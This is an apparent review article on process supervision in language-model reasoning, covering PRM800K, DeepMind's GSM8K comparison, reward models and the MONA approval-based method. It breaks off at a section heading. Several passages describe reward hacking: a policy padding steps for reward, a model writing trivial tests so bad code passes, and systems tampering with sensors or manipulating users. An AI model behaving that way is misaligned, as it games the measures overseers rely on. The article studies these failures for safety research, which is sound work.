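# Process supervision from PRM800K to the training of reasoning models

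## What it means to supervise reasoning steps

Process supervision is a way of training language models in which people or programs give feedback on each step of a model's reasoning. The usual alternative, outcome supervision, checks only the final answer. The difference matters most in subjects such as mathematics, where a solution can go wrong early and still reach the right answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first broad comparison of the two. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, introduced PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 human labels on individual steps, and reported that process supervision was both safer and more accurate. Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research lab Ought, had already urged developers to adopt process-based training in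 *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022).

Both kinds of supervision start from a chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its final answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a six-billion-parameter model's success rate on school word problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained it to give answers without working. Process supervision acts directly on the written steps and only indirectly on the computation that produces them. The steps need not match that computation, and Uesato and colleagues warn that most of the reasoning may happen in the network's internal activity, which readers can't see in the text.

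Two sets of problems recur in this work. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH contains 12,500 much harder problems, such as simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, each with an answer that a program can check.

### Samples, votes and reward models

The generator is the model that writes the solutions. It picks its words partly at random, so it can produce different solutions and answers when run again on the same problem. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples many solutions and takes the most common final answer, without needing an additional model.

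Voting fails whenever the generator's most common answer is wrong. Best-of-N can do better, but it needs a reward model, which is a model trained to score another model's output. It samples N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. The generator that Lightman and colleagues used solved the tangent problem above about once in a thousand attempts, yet their reward model ranked a correct solution first out of 1,860 samples. They picked that example for display, and reward models do make mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they sampled up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall, which they attributed to the growing risk of sampling a wrong solution that the reward model scores highly.

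Outcome and process supervision train reward models on different labels. An outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether a whole solution reaches the right answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) represents the ORM's output as a single probability, p = ORM(q, x), where q is the question and x is the response. A process reward model (PRM) returns a probability for every step, pₜ = PRM([q, x₁ … xₜ₋₁], xₜ), which is the chance that step t is correct given the question and the steps before it.

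ORM labels also cost almost nothing where an answer key exists, because a program can produce them. No comparable automatic method existed for labelling steps when the DeepMind and OpenAI teams began, so both relied on human labellers.

### Two mistakes that cancel

Suppose a generator tries to solve the equation 3(x − 4) + 2 = 11, whose solution is x = 7, and writes the four steps below. The last column gives invented examples of the probabilities a PRM might assign.

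| Step | What the generator writes | Correct? | PRM probability |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | Expand the bracket: 3x − 12 + 2 = 11 | Yes | 0.98 |
| 2 | Combine the constants: 3x − 14 = 11 | No, −12 + 2 is −10 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Add 14 to both sides: 3x = 21 | No, 11 + 14 is 25 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Divide by 3: x = 7 | Yes, given step 3 | 0.95 |

The slip in step 2 would push the right-hand side 4 too high, and the slip in step 3 takes the 4 off again.

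Final-answer checking compares 7 with the answer key and passes the solution. An ORM is then trained on the whole solution, including the bad arithmetic, as an example of correct work. In Lightman and colleagues' set-up, every token (a word or part of a word) in the solution is labelled "correct".

A person labeling the steps would mark step 1 correct and step 2 incorrect. Lightman and colleagues supervised only up to the first wrong step, so steps 3 and 4 would get no label. Uesato and colleagues trained their PRM on whether the steps *so far* were correct, so every step from the first major mistake onward counts as incorrect, even step 4, where the division itself is right. Under either convention, the reward model learns where the solution first went wrong. An ORM has to infer this from many whole solutions, and in this example it would get no sign of the error.

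A trace error is a wrong step in a solution whose final answer is correct. Uesato and colleagues measured how often such solutions contain at least one, because checking the final answer, the easy and obvious filter, lets them all through. In one example they give from GSM8K, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, he goes out three times a day, and the problem asks how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly answered 12, but its solution stated that "there are 2 days in a day".

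Ranking whole solutions with a PRM requires combining the step probabilities into a single score. For this solution, the product, which estimates the chance that every step is correct, is 0.98 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 0.11. The minimum, which depends only on the weakest step, is 0.30. Both scores are well below those of a clean solution, but the two rules can rank solutions that look sound differently. Ten steps at 0.95 each have a product of 0.60 and a minimum of 0.95, while four steps at 0.90 each have a product of 0.66 and a minimum of 0.90, so the shorter solution ranks higher by product but lower by minimum. Lightman and colleagues noted the product's slight bias against longer solutions and used it anyway; on their test problems, the choice of rule changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

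### Choosing a solution and training a model

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of step scores into two groups: improving a model's output at inference time and training the model by reinforcement learning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same two reasons for wanting a process reward model.

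Best-of-N is applied at inference time. It leaves the generator unchanged and uses the scores only to choose which of its finished solutions the user sees. The OpenAI study worked entirely this way. Lightman and colleagues kept one generator fixed at each model size and deliberately left out reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, which is then called the policy. The policy writes solutions, each solution receives a reward, and training makes high-reward output more likely. Uesato and colleagues treat each reasoning step as an action that the policy chooses based on the problem and everything it has written so far. The reward can come from checking the final answer, which makes the training outcome-based reinforcement learning. It can also come from an ORM or, step by step, from a PRM.

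A flawed reward model does more damage in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N selection. In best-of-N, the worst it can do is pick a bad solution from those the generator would have written anyway. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns to produce whatever scores well, including outputs that score well only because of the reward model's flaws. For example, if a PRM gives the maximum score to any true sentence and the policy collects a reward for each step, the policy can raise its total by restating the problem repeatedly. This is reward hacking, in which the reward goes up without the behaviour that the designers wanted. Picking good solutions is therefore an easier test for a PRM than serving safely as a training signal.

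### Two meanings of "process-based"

In the papers on mathematics, process-based feedback means labels for whether steps are correct. Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, often use the same term for an idea from the researcher Paul Christiano. He proposed that the reward for an action should depend on an overseer's evaluation of that action, and never on the consequences of carrying it out. "Approval-based feedback" is a clearer name for this idea.

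Specialists have confused the two. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes recounts that it took him many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to find out what a colleague meant by the term. The method does not limit the hidden reasoning between one visible step and the next, though he had assumed it must. In his example, an AI thinks for five hours, with no human able to see its reasoning, and then proposes to send a particular email. Even though nobody has labelled any reasoning steps, the feedback counts as process-based if the AI had no contact with the outside world during those hours and the training signal comes from people who judge the proposal without acting on it.

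Process supervision in the mathematical sense can also depend entirely on outcomes. One cheap way to label a step, for example, is to sample many continuations from it and count how many reach the right answer. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study that formalizes approval-based feedback, rules out such labels because they depend on outcomes.

In school mathematics the two ideas are hard to tell apart, which is probably why they came to share a name. Uesato and colleagues point out that the only actions in GSM8K are reasoning steps. A line of algebra changes nothing in the world, so a person's verdict on it can serve as both a correctness label and approval. Once a model's actions have effects, the choice of training objective matters. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the reward for the present step plus the expected rewards for later ones, r₁ + γr₂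 + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future rewards. Training can therefore reinforce an early step because it leads to a large reward later, even when every step has its own score. Farquhar and colleagues set γ to zero and replace the later rewards with an overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how useful the action will be.

The researchers tried both objectives on a programming task. A model was rewarded first for writing valid test cases, then for writing a program, according to how many of its own tests the program passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, with a separate reward at each step, the model learned to write tests so simple that a bad program could pass them. With the same rewards but γ set to zero, it did not learn to do this, and its programs did better on tests it had never seen. In another task, on loan applications, reward hacking returned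 when the researchers let a frozen copy of a model finish the job and used the result as the "approval".

These settings are small and purpose-built, with two steps each, but they are enough to show that step-level rewards do not provide the protection that approval-based feedback is meant to offer. A result about one kind of feedback need not hold for the other. For example, a PRM's success on MATH is no evidence that an agent acting in the world will refrain from tampering with its own tests.

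### Alignment tax and capabilities externality

Making an AI system safer can reduce its performance, add to the expense of developing it and delay its release. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the PRM800K paper, calls these alignment taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computing power the safer model needs to match a less safe one. If it can do so only by writing two answers every time and keeping the better one, the tax is 100%. Because customers can easily switch between suppliers of language models, he thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in that market.

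An alignment tax is negative when the safer method also performs better. Lightman and colleagues claimed this for process supervision and suggested that it could lead more developers to adopt the method. Their claim covers performance but not development cost, and collecting hundreds of thousands of human labels costs much more than checking answers automatically.

Others would count the same gain as a drawback. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the term "capabilities externality" for cases where safety research has the side effect of making AI systems more capable in general. They count reasoning on typical problems as a general capability, and they hold that added capability can help or harm safety. They therefore ask safety researchers to measure a method's effects on both safety and capabilities, and to show that it improves the balance between them.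 If a reward model helps a generator solve more MATH problems, Leike would call the gain a negative alignment tax, while Hendrycks and Mazeika would call it a capabilities externality and consider the reward model's net effect on safety unclear until someone weighs both effects.

OpenAI's researchers hoped that better results would lead more people to use a safer method. Step-level feedback did spread after 2023. How much of that was due to the safety argument, and how much to the benchmark gains?

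## 2022 to early 2023: the safety argument and the first test

The safety case for process supervision came before any broad test of it. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by Stuhlmüller and Byun, made the case in April 2022, while Ought was building Elicit, an AI research assistant. A process-based system, as they define it, splits a task into parts that people understand, and its developers supervise each part directly. This is broader than labeling lines of arithmetic. The developers of an outcome-based system tune the whole system for its final results and don't need to know what the parts do. Stuhlmüller and Byun gave most of the credit for any new ideas to Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, first author of DeepMind's study seven months later.

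### Ought's argument

The argument for process supervision starts with its usefulness for important tasks that have no outcomes to learn from, or none that arrive in time, such as forecasting a vaccine's effects over decades, choosing policies or doing theoretical research. People already trust work of this kind because of the reasoning behind it. Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because its deployment followed a plan they understood. Outcome data is much easier to collect on whether a system keeps people watching videos or persuades them in short conversations. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted AI to help with the long-range questions at least as much as with persuasion.

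The safety argument came with a capability claim from the start, but that claim was about tasks that have no answer key. GSM8K and MATH both have answer keys, so a higher score on either is weak evidence for what Ought had promised.

The second premise is that systems might game their measures. Developers can usually measure only whether things seem good, and it might be easier for a capable system to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution than to do the job well. Training on outcomes would then reward the tampering. Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed basing each component on an argument that it will fill its role, and limiting the computation that nobody can interpret. They called this "safety by construction", but claimed only that developers "may be able to avoid this failure mode".

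Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric. Once developers start tuning the parts together for a global score, the parts lose their separate meanings and going back is hard, which creates lock-in. A process-based system might resist this if one of its components vetoed changes that made the system harder to understand, but Stuhlmüller and Byun admitted that this protection was narrow. One reader on the forum LessWrong asked why anybody would install such a veto when the pressure to optimise the final result would be so strong. Another doubted that people could predict the failures of a process with thousands of lines of code any better than those of a system trained for a known objective, and suggested using scarce human supervision to specify the objective.

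In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun thought either process-based or outcome-based systems could still prevail. Most software used little machine learning, which put process-based systems ahead, but in computer vision and language processing end-to-end training had already beaten more structured methods. DeepMind and OpenAI also had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process. Stuhlmüller and Byun concluded that developers should start building the know-how for process-based systems, so that a workable alternative would exist if early advanced systems caused trouble. They also thought impressive results from process-based feedback might change researchers' preferences. When the PRM800K paper came out about a year later, OpenAI likewise hoped that strong performance would win people over to process supervision.

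Ought also had to answer the worry that a better reasoning tool would speed up AI development in general. It told a reader of its theory of change that if Elicit were useful enough to do that, it would also be very useful to safety researchers, and that Ought expected Elicit to lower the risk of catastrophe overall. That reply doesn't settle the matter for anyone who shares Hendrycks and Mazeika's concern, since helping both equally doesn't advance safety relative to general AI development. Ought said it would favor safety by concentrating on safety-related research, and admitted that it wasn't yet doing so very well.

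Ought's own experiments tested the capability claim only in part. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) split questions about scientific papers into smaller tasks for a language model, looked for the step that failed, and repaired it. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a medical trial, and from 38% to 69% on a set of questions about language-processing papers. These gains are useful, but the developers had the correct answers throughout and used them to find the faults, which would not be possible for a thirty-year forecast.

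### Anthropic's endorsement

In March 2023, Anthropic took up the idea in *Core views on AI safety*, which compares outcome-oriented learning to trial and error, and process-oriented learning to practising with a coach who cares more about method than winning. Anthropic expected that human experts would still understand each step, because it would have to be justified to them. It also expected that AI systems would not be rewarded for succeeding in inscrutable or harmful ways, and that people or their proxies would penalise steps towards deception or acquiring resources. It concluded that process-oriented learning "may be the most promising path" to safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human level.

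Anthropic offered this "at least on a conceptual level" and gave no experimental results for it. The last benefit depends on an overseer recognising a deceptive step, which a good deception would prevent. Anthropic wanted to reward processes for their "efficacy" as well as their comprehensibility, but if overseers judge efficacy by results, the training signal again depends partly on outcomes. In the same document, Anthropic suggested that safety research which makes models more valuable may encourage developers to invest more in safety. That passage was about human feedback in general, but OpenAI gave similar reasoning two months later.

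### How DeepMind set up the comparison

By then DeepMind had run its experiment, which seems to have begun as alignment work. The recruitment post *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* lists evaluating process-based feedback on an existing benchmark as a possible project. *DeepMind alignment team's strategy* includes process-based feedback among the projects of the Scalable Alignment team, led by Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the study.

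Uesato and colleagues prepared a 70-billion-parameter language model in two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate human-written worked solutions to GSM8K's training problems. The researchers counted this as process-based because the solutions demonstrate every step. The second was few-shot prompting, in which they gave the model five worked examples and no other human reasoning. Imitation requires hundreds of tokens of human-written text per problem, while a final answer requires one to four.

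To train the ORM, they usually sampled 96 solutions per problem and labelled every step in a solution according to whether its final answer was right. Their ORM therefore scores each step, as a PRM does, but its score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. Training the PRM required human annotators, who saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution. They marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to solve the problem.

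The annotation budget was small, so the researchers chose problems where the fine-tuned model's majority vote was wrong and had three solutions to each labeled. Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed the qualifying test, and the team later discarded the work of four of those 21. After also dropping ambiguous problems, they had 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. With so little data, they started the PRM from the trained ORM's parameters and adjusted it only slightly. Their PRM was in effect an ORM with a modest amount of human step feedback added, which limits how much the two could differ.

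At test time the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. For each final answer, the researchers added up the probabilities that the reward model gave to the solutions reaching it. They chose the answer with the largest total and kept its highest-scoring solution. For example, if three solutions answered 12 with scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, they would lose to a single solution that answered 14 with a score of 0.9. Without a reward model, the researchers used majority voting.

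They also trained the generator by expert iteration, a form of reinforcement learning that alternates between two operations. A search first finds better solutions than the model usually writes, and the model then learns to imitate them. The three versions differ in the search:

- Final-answer training samples 96 whole solutions and learns from those with the right answer.
- ORM training samples 96 whole solutions and learns from the one that the ORM scores highest.
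- PRM training builds a solution step by step. It samples 96 candidates for the next step, keeps the one that the PRM scores highest, and continues until it reaches an answer or has written 15 steps.

### Similar accuracy, fewer bad steps

The error rates below are percentages. "Five examples" means the few-shot start and "worked solutions" means supervised fine-tuning.

| Start and further training | Selection | Trace error (range) | Final-answer error |
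|--|--|--|--|
| Five examples, final-answer training | Majority vote | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 23.5 |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 22.3 |
| Five examples, final-answer training | ORM | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 16.6 |
| Worked solutions | ORM | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 14.8 |
| Worked solutions | PRM | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) | 14.1 |
| Worked solutions, final-answer training | ORM | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) | 14.2 |
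| Five examples, ORM training | ORM | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 13.8 |
| Worked solutions, ORM training | ORM | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 12.7 |
| Worked solutions, PRM training | PRM | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 12.9 |

The two kinds of reward model led to nearly the same final-answer accuracy. With the same generator, the final-answer error was 14.8% with ORM reranking and 14.1% with PRM reranking, a difference of about nine problems out of 1,319. When the researchers also used the reward models for training, the ORM did slightly better. Both kinds improved on the best earlier GSM8K result, an error of 16.8%.

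Trace error rates differed much more. The model that learned only from five examples and final answers made trace errors in 12.4% of its correct-answer solutions, even after ORM reranking, compared with 3.8% for the PRM-trained model. In one flawed solution, the model calculated that a leaking boat had taken on 1.6 litres of water, but then gave the correct answer of 16.

These percentages are rough. Two people rated 200 correct-answer solutions from each model, and each figure is an average across raters. The low end of each range counts only the solutions that both raters faulted, and the high end counts those that either did. The ranges for 12.4% and 3.8% overlap. The raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but because most solutions were sound, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues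 also printed five randomly chosen trace errors and judged that one was not an error, because the annotator had objected to a blank line.

The 12.4% and 3.8% results also differ in both the model's starting point and its later training. When the researchers started with worked solutions and then applied final-answer training, ORM reranking reduced trace error to 3.7%, as low as PRM training did. So training on answers did not harm the reasoning of a model that had first learned from human solutions. The annotators' step labels alone account for very little of the difference. Replacing the ORM with the PRM on the same generator lowered trace error from 4.4% to 3.5%, or about two solutions in 200.

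Later work has not settled the size of the problem. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that human checkers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of 117 correct answers to olympiad-type problems from models trained on outcomes. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that such training made a 32-billion-parameter model more likely to get both the reasoning and the answer right. Both findings can be true if training improves the reasoning but still leaves it poor. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), Palandye, Glick and Kaul did a small rerun on GSM8K and found the reverse of DeepMind's pattern, with higher accuracy but less valid reasoning under step rewards. However, they judged the reasoning on only 45 questions.

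### The reward model that learned more than its labels

The most awkward finding for the case for step labels was that the ORM's predictions matched human step labels more often than outcome labels (85% versus 77% across all steps in the validation set), even though it had learned only from final answers.

Part of this gap arises because the outcome label marks even a sound first step as incorrect if the solution goes wrong later, which no reader of that step could have predicted. But the ORM also agreed better with the step labels on the last step alone, where this explanation doesn't apply. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for the network than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the solution's. The drop in trace errors is consistent with this. Among solutions that all had the correct answer, ORM reranking cut these errors from 11.4%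 to 4.4%, which a model that checked only answers could not have done.

This would also explain why training with the ORM worked so well. Starting from five examples, ORM training cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% without any human step labels. Starting from worked solutions, it reached 3.4%, the lowest figure in the study, though PRM training was close behind at 3.8%. Developers could apparently get most of the benefit of process supervision from labels that a program produces for free.

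Uesato and colleagues warned that this might not hold outside mathematics. In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards good steps. In other settings bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant might manipulate its users into reporting that they are satisfied. They argued that approval-based feedback would not reward such manipulation, but they could not test this on GSM8K. The study's safety evidence concerns whether the model's working is readable and correct, which matters to a student or anyone else who relies on the explanation.

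The researchers advised supervising outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process otherwise. They pointed out that process supervision requires expertise as well as labels. For example, a program can optimise a chip layout for power use and area, but judging the design step by step takes people who know how to lay out chips.

Sounder reasoning did seem to have one practical use, which was to help a system avoid wrong answers by declining problems. When the system could decline the 30% of problems on which its reward model was least confident, final-answer error on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Error fell about fivefold for models that began with worked solutions and threefold for the one trained only on final answers. But on pre-algebra problems from MATH, which none of the models had trained on, all got 60% to 70% wrong, with no visible trend by type of supervision.

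Early in 2023, the evidence was that process supervision made reasoning sounder but did not clearly improve accuracy. That January, Reppert and colleagues similarly summarized DeepMind's result as better reasoning steps that required more labels. They expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush" process supervision on performance unless someone built the infrastructure to scale process supervision. In May, Lightman and colleagues reported a clear gain in accuracy and attributed DeepMind's different result to the small number of step labels it had collected.

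## May 2023: PRM800K and the claim of a negative alignment tax

Uesato and colleagues had human labels for 1,560 solutions to grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues collected them for about 75,000 solutions to competition problems, and with that much data process supervision took a clear lead in accuracy. OpenAI announced the result on 31 May 2023 and released the labels as PRM800K. It also concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, so developers might adopt a safer method simply because it works better. The evidence that process supervision improves accuracy is good, within limits, but there is much less evidence that it is safer.

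### How OpenAI made the labels

The solutions came from the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next token. The researchers trained it further on mathematical text, then taught it to write one step per line so that people could mark its work. To teach it this format, they had it solve MATH training problems, kept the solutions with correct answers, and fine-tuned it on those. They intended this fine-tuning to teach the format, not new skills.

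Labellers gave each step one of three ratings. A neutral step was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also moved the solution forward. Everything else was negative, including steps that were true but unreasonable. One problem in the dataset is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. GPT-4 first restated the goal and then proposed to factor both numbers, and the labeller rated these two steps neutral. In the third step, GPT-4 wrote 200,000 as 2⁵ · 10⁴, which equals 320,000. The labeller rated this step negative and did not label the later ones.

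The labellers knew the right answer to each problem but saw no worked solution, because the researchers did not want to steer them towards one method. Candidates first had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. The team later mixed more test questions into the real work to identify labellers whose quality was slipping. In the July talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) said that OpenAI ended up recruiting mathematics and physics PhD students who wanted a job like a teaching assistantship but with slightly better pay.

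Collection had two phases. In the first, labellers rated several alternative versions of each step and could write their own if all were bad. The alternatives were repetitive, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but hardly advanced the solution. This phase produced only about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the total. In the second phase, GPT-4 wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped rating at the first negative step.

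Stopping at the first mistake saved time and kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple. For a correct solution, both methods give the same information, that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, but process supervision also shows where it is. Lightman and colleagues argued that, on problems without an answer key, the two kinds of label would also take people about the same effort, since judging a solution would require looking for its first mistake anyway.

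The researchers also used a form of active learning, choosing which solutions to show the labellers by what the current PRM got wrong. A solution with an obvious mistake teaches a reward model little, so they looked for "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which their current best PRM rated highly even though the final answer was wrong. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these. In each of the second phase's ten rounds, the team sampled new solutions, ranked them with the PRM, sent the most convincing wrong ones to the labellers and retrained the PRM on everything collected so far.

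This choice skewed the dataset toward solutions with wrong answers. In the first phase, 85.1% of solutions reached a correct answer, but in the second only 13.2% did. Even so, 74.1% of the steps labelled in the second phase were correct, since a failed solution can contain many good steps before its first bad one.

The raw dataset contains 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing the quality-control questions and the steps labellers could not complete, the team trained on about 800,000 labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

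MATH originally set aside 5,000 of its 12,500 problems for testing. As the labellers rated more solutions to the same training problems, the researchers worried that the PRM would overfit, learning the peculiarities of those problems instead of how to check reasoning. So they moved 4,500 test problems into the training set and kept 500, picked at random, for the final evaluation.

### What the PRM learned to predict

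The PRM reads a solution and, after the last token of each step, predicts the label a person would give. Training raises the probability of the labels that people did give, which means maximising

Σₜ log P(yₜ | q, x₁ … xₜ),

where q is the question, x₁ … xₜ are the steps so far, and yₜ is the label for step t: positive, neutral or negative. The sum stops at the first negative step. Because each label is a single token, this is ordinary language-model training with unusual text, and one pass over a finished solution yields a score for every step.

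To rank solutions, the researchers treated neutral steps as good ones. A step's score pₜ is then the probability that it is positive or neutral, and the solution's score is the product p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ. Padding a solution with true but useless remarks can't raise this product, though it could raise a sum of step rewards.

### Accuracy on MATH and on new exams

The researchers graded each method by whether the solution it picked had the right final answer. For MATH, the choice was among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and for the recent exams among 100. Lightman and colleagues reported these percentages:

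| Test | Problems | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| MATH, held-out problems | 500 | 78.2 | 72.4 | 69.6 |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 |
| All recent exams | 234 | 72.9 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

On MATH, the PRM led the ORM by 29 problems out of 500. The lead grew with the number of samples and held at every level of difficulty. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse with more samples, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it could score too highly. The PRM stayed accurate on the same pool. Lightman and colleagues showed how much the results varied with the sample of solutions, but not how much they might vary with a different set of 500 problems.

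Most of the progress on MATH that year did not come from reward models. "Let's Verify Step by Step" gave the previous best result as 50.3%, from Google's Minerva model. OpenAI's final result was 78.2%, but GPT-4 with majority voting already reached 69.6%, so step labels account for at most 8.6 of the 27.9 points gained over Minerva.

The exams checked for memorisation. MATH problems circulate online, and the researchers could not guarantee that they had removed all of them from GPT-4's training data, though they expected any that remained to help every method about equally. The AP exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and the AMC mathematics competitions were newer than GPT-4's pretraining data. The PRM scored highest on all of them.

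The ORM lost to plain majority voting on all three AP subjects. It beat voting overall only because of the AMC, where voting did badly. Comparing the PRM only with the ORM therefore overstates the benefit of step labels on the AP exams. In calculus, the PRM led the ORM by 17.8 points but led voting by only 6.7. The tests are small, and that 6.7-point lead amounts to three questions.

### Repairing an unequal comparison

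The two large reward models were trained on very different data. The PRM's training set contained many deliberately selected wrong-answer solutions. The ORM was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set more than ten times as large and with no solutions in common. The researchers could not train the ORM on PRM800K alone because so few of its solutions had correct answers. They tried mixing PRM800K solutions with random ones, but the ORM did not improve. The researchers considered each reward model the best they could build with its kind of supervision, so the result reflects differences in training data as well as in the kind of label.

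The ORM was also handicapped by its labels, which came from checking final answers, so it learned to approve solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues were unsure whether to attribute this to outcome supervision in general, since a more careful judge of outcomes would not approve such solutions.

Settling these questions with human labels would have meant paying for several more datasets, and Lightman said the team "only got one go" at the full process with GPT-4. Instead, the researchers used the finished PRM as a substitute for the labellers. They took small models, pretrained with roughly 200 times less computing power than GPT-4, sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator, and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

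- **Final answer.** A program marks the solution correct if its answer matches the key.
- **Outcome label from the large PRM.** The solution is correct only if the large PRM accepts every step.
- **Step labels from the large PRM.** Each step gets a label, up to the first one that the large PRM rejects.

The large PRM rejected a step if it assigned the step a probability above 20% of being negative. The researchers chose this low threshold because they had noticed that the model had a slight tendency to approve too many steps.

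Checking only the final answer misses the errors in the solution to 3(x − 4) + 2 = 11, because the two mistakes cancel. If the large PRM detects the bad arithmetic, its outcome label marks the whole solution incorrect, and its step labels also show that the first error is in step 2.

The small reward models differed only in their training labels, so any differences in performance must come from the labels. The researchers used each model to choose from 500 solutions per test problem, and repeated the training three times with different random seeds. Models trained on step labels performed best at every training set size. Those trained on outcome labels from the large PRM came second, clearly ahead of those trained on labels from final-answer checking.

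The PRM's advantage came partly from avoiding trace errors and partly from labels that showed where each wrong solution first failed. An ORM has to infer that location, which is especially hard on difficult problems, where most solutions contain an error and another "incorrect" label adds little information. Lightman thought that much more outcome data might close this part of the gap.

The researchers considered outcome labels from the large PRM a fairer baseline than final-answer checking, because they suspected that right answers with wrong reasoning are unusually common in MATH, but they invited readers to decide for themselves. They were right for the purpose of isolating the value of knowing where an error is. But for a developer who has an answer key and is deciding whether to pay for step labels, final-answer checking is the better baseline because it is free, whereas the large PRM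 could provide outcome labels only after people had labelled 800,000 steps.

A weakness of this experiment is that the large PRM's labels are probably easier for a small model to learn than human labels, because a reward model always labels the same solution the same way, while human labellers disagree and get tired. Both kinds of label from the large PRM may therefore look better than human labels would. The researchers still graded the chosen solutions against the answer key, so the result is not circular.

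The small-model results may also explain DeepMind's finding. In the OpenAI data, a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. As the number of labelled solutions grew, process supervision did better than outcome supervision. This advantage did not require a model as large as GPT-4.

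### What active learning saved

The researchers used the same set-up to test whether showing labellers convincing wrong answers had been worthwhile. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more solutions to each. They then picked solutions for labelling, of which 80% were the most convincing with wrong answers and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. The large PRM again provided the labels.

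The researchers estimated from the slopes of the fitted lines that this method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random solutions. The benefit seemed to shrink with the largest training set, possibly because picking 200 solutions out of 1,000 leaves less room to be selective.

The 2.6-fold figure comes from a single round of selection. OpenAI collected PRM800K over ten rounds and retrained its PRM between them. When the researchers tried something similar with small models, training became unstable for reasons they could not identify, and the results were no better than without retraining. They still expected some form of retraining to help. There is good evidence for selecting convincing wrong solutions, but none that ten rounds with retraining worked better than one.

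### The argument for a negative alignment tax

Lightman and colleagues set out their safety argument in two paragraphs near the end of the paper. It runs as follows:

1. Process supervision is safer than outcome supervision, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse and does not rely on good results as a sign of good behaviour.
2. Safer methods sometimes reduce performance, and developers under pressure to release the most capable model may then avoid them.
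3. Process supervision improves performance.
4. Developers may therefore adopt it more widely, which would be good for alignment.

Claiming a *negative* tax was ambitious. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes a forum wiki whose best case is "No Tax". But OpenAI had a precedent. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike had pointed out that training on human feedback sometimes raises benchmark scores. People even preferred a small version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback to follow instructions, to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Customers had wanted that alignment method for its own sake, so it was reasonable to hope they would want another.

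### Was the method safer?

The experiments did not test this. Lightman and colleagues supported it with an argument and earlier work, mainly Ought's essay and DeepMind's finding about trace errors.

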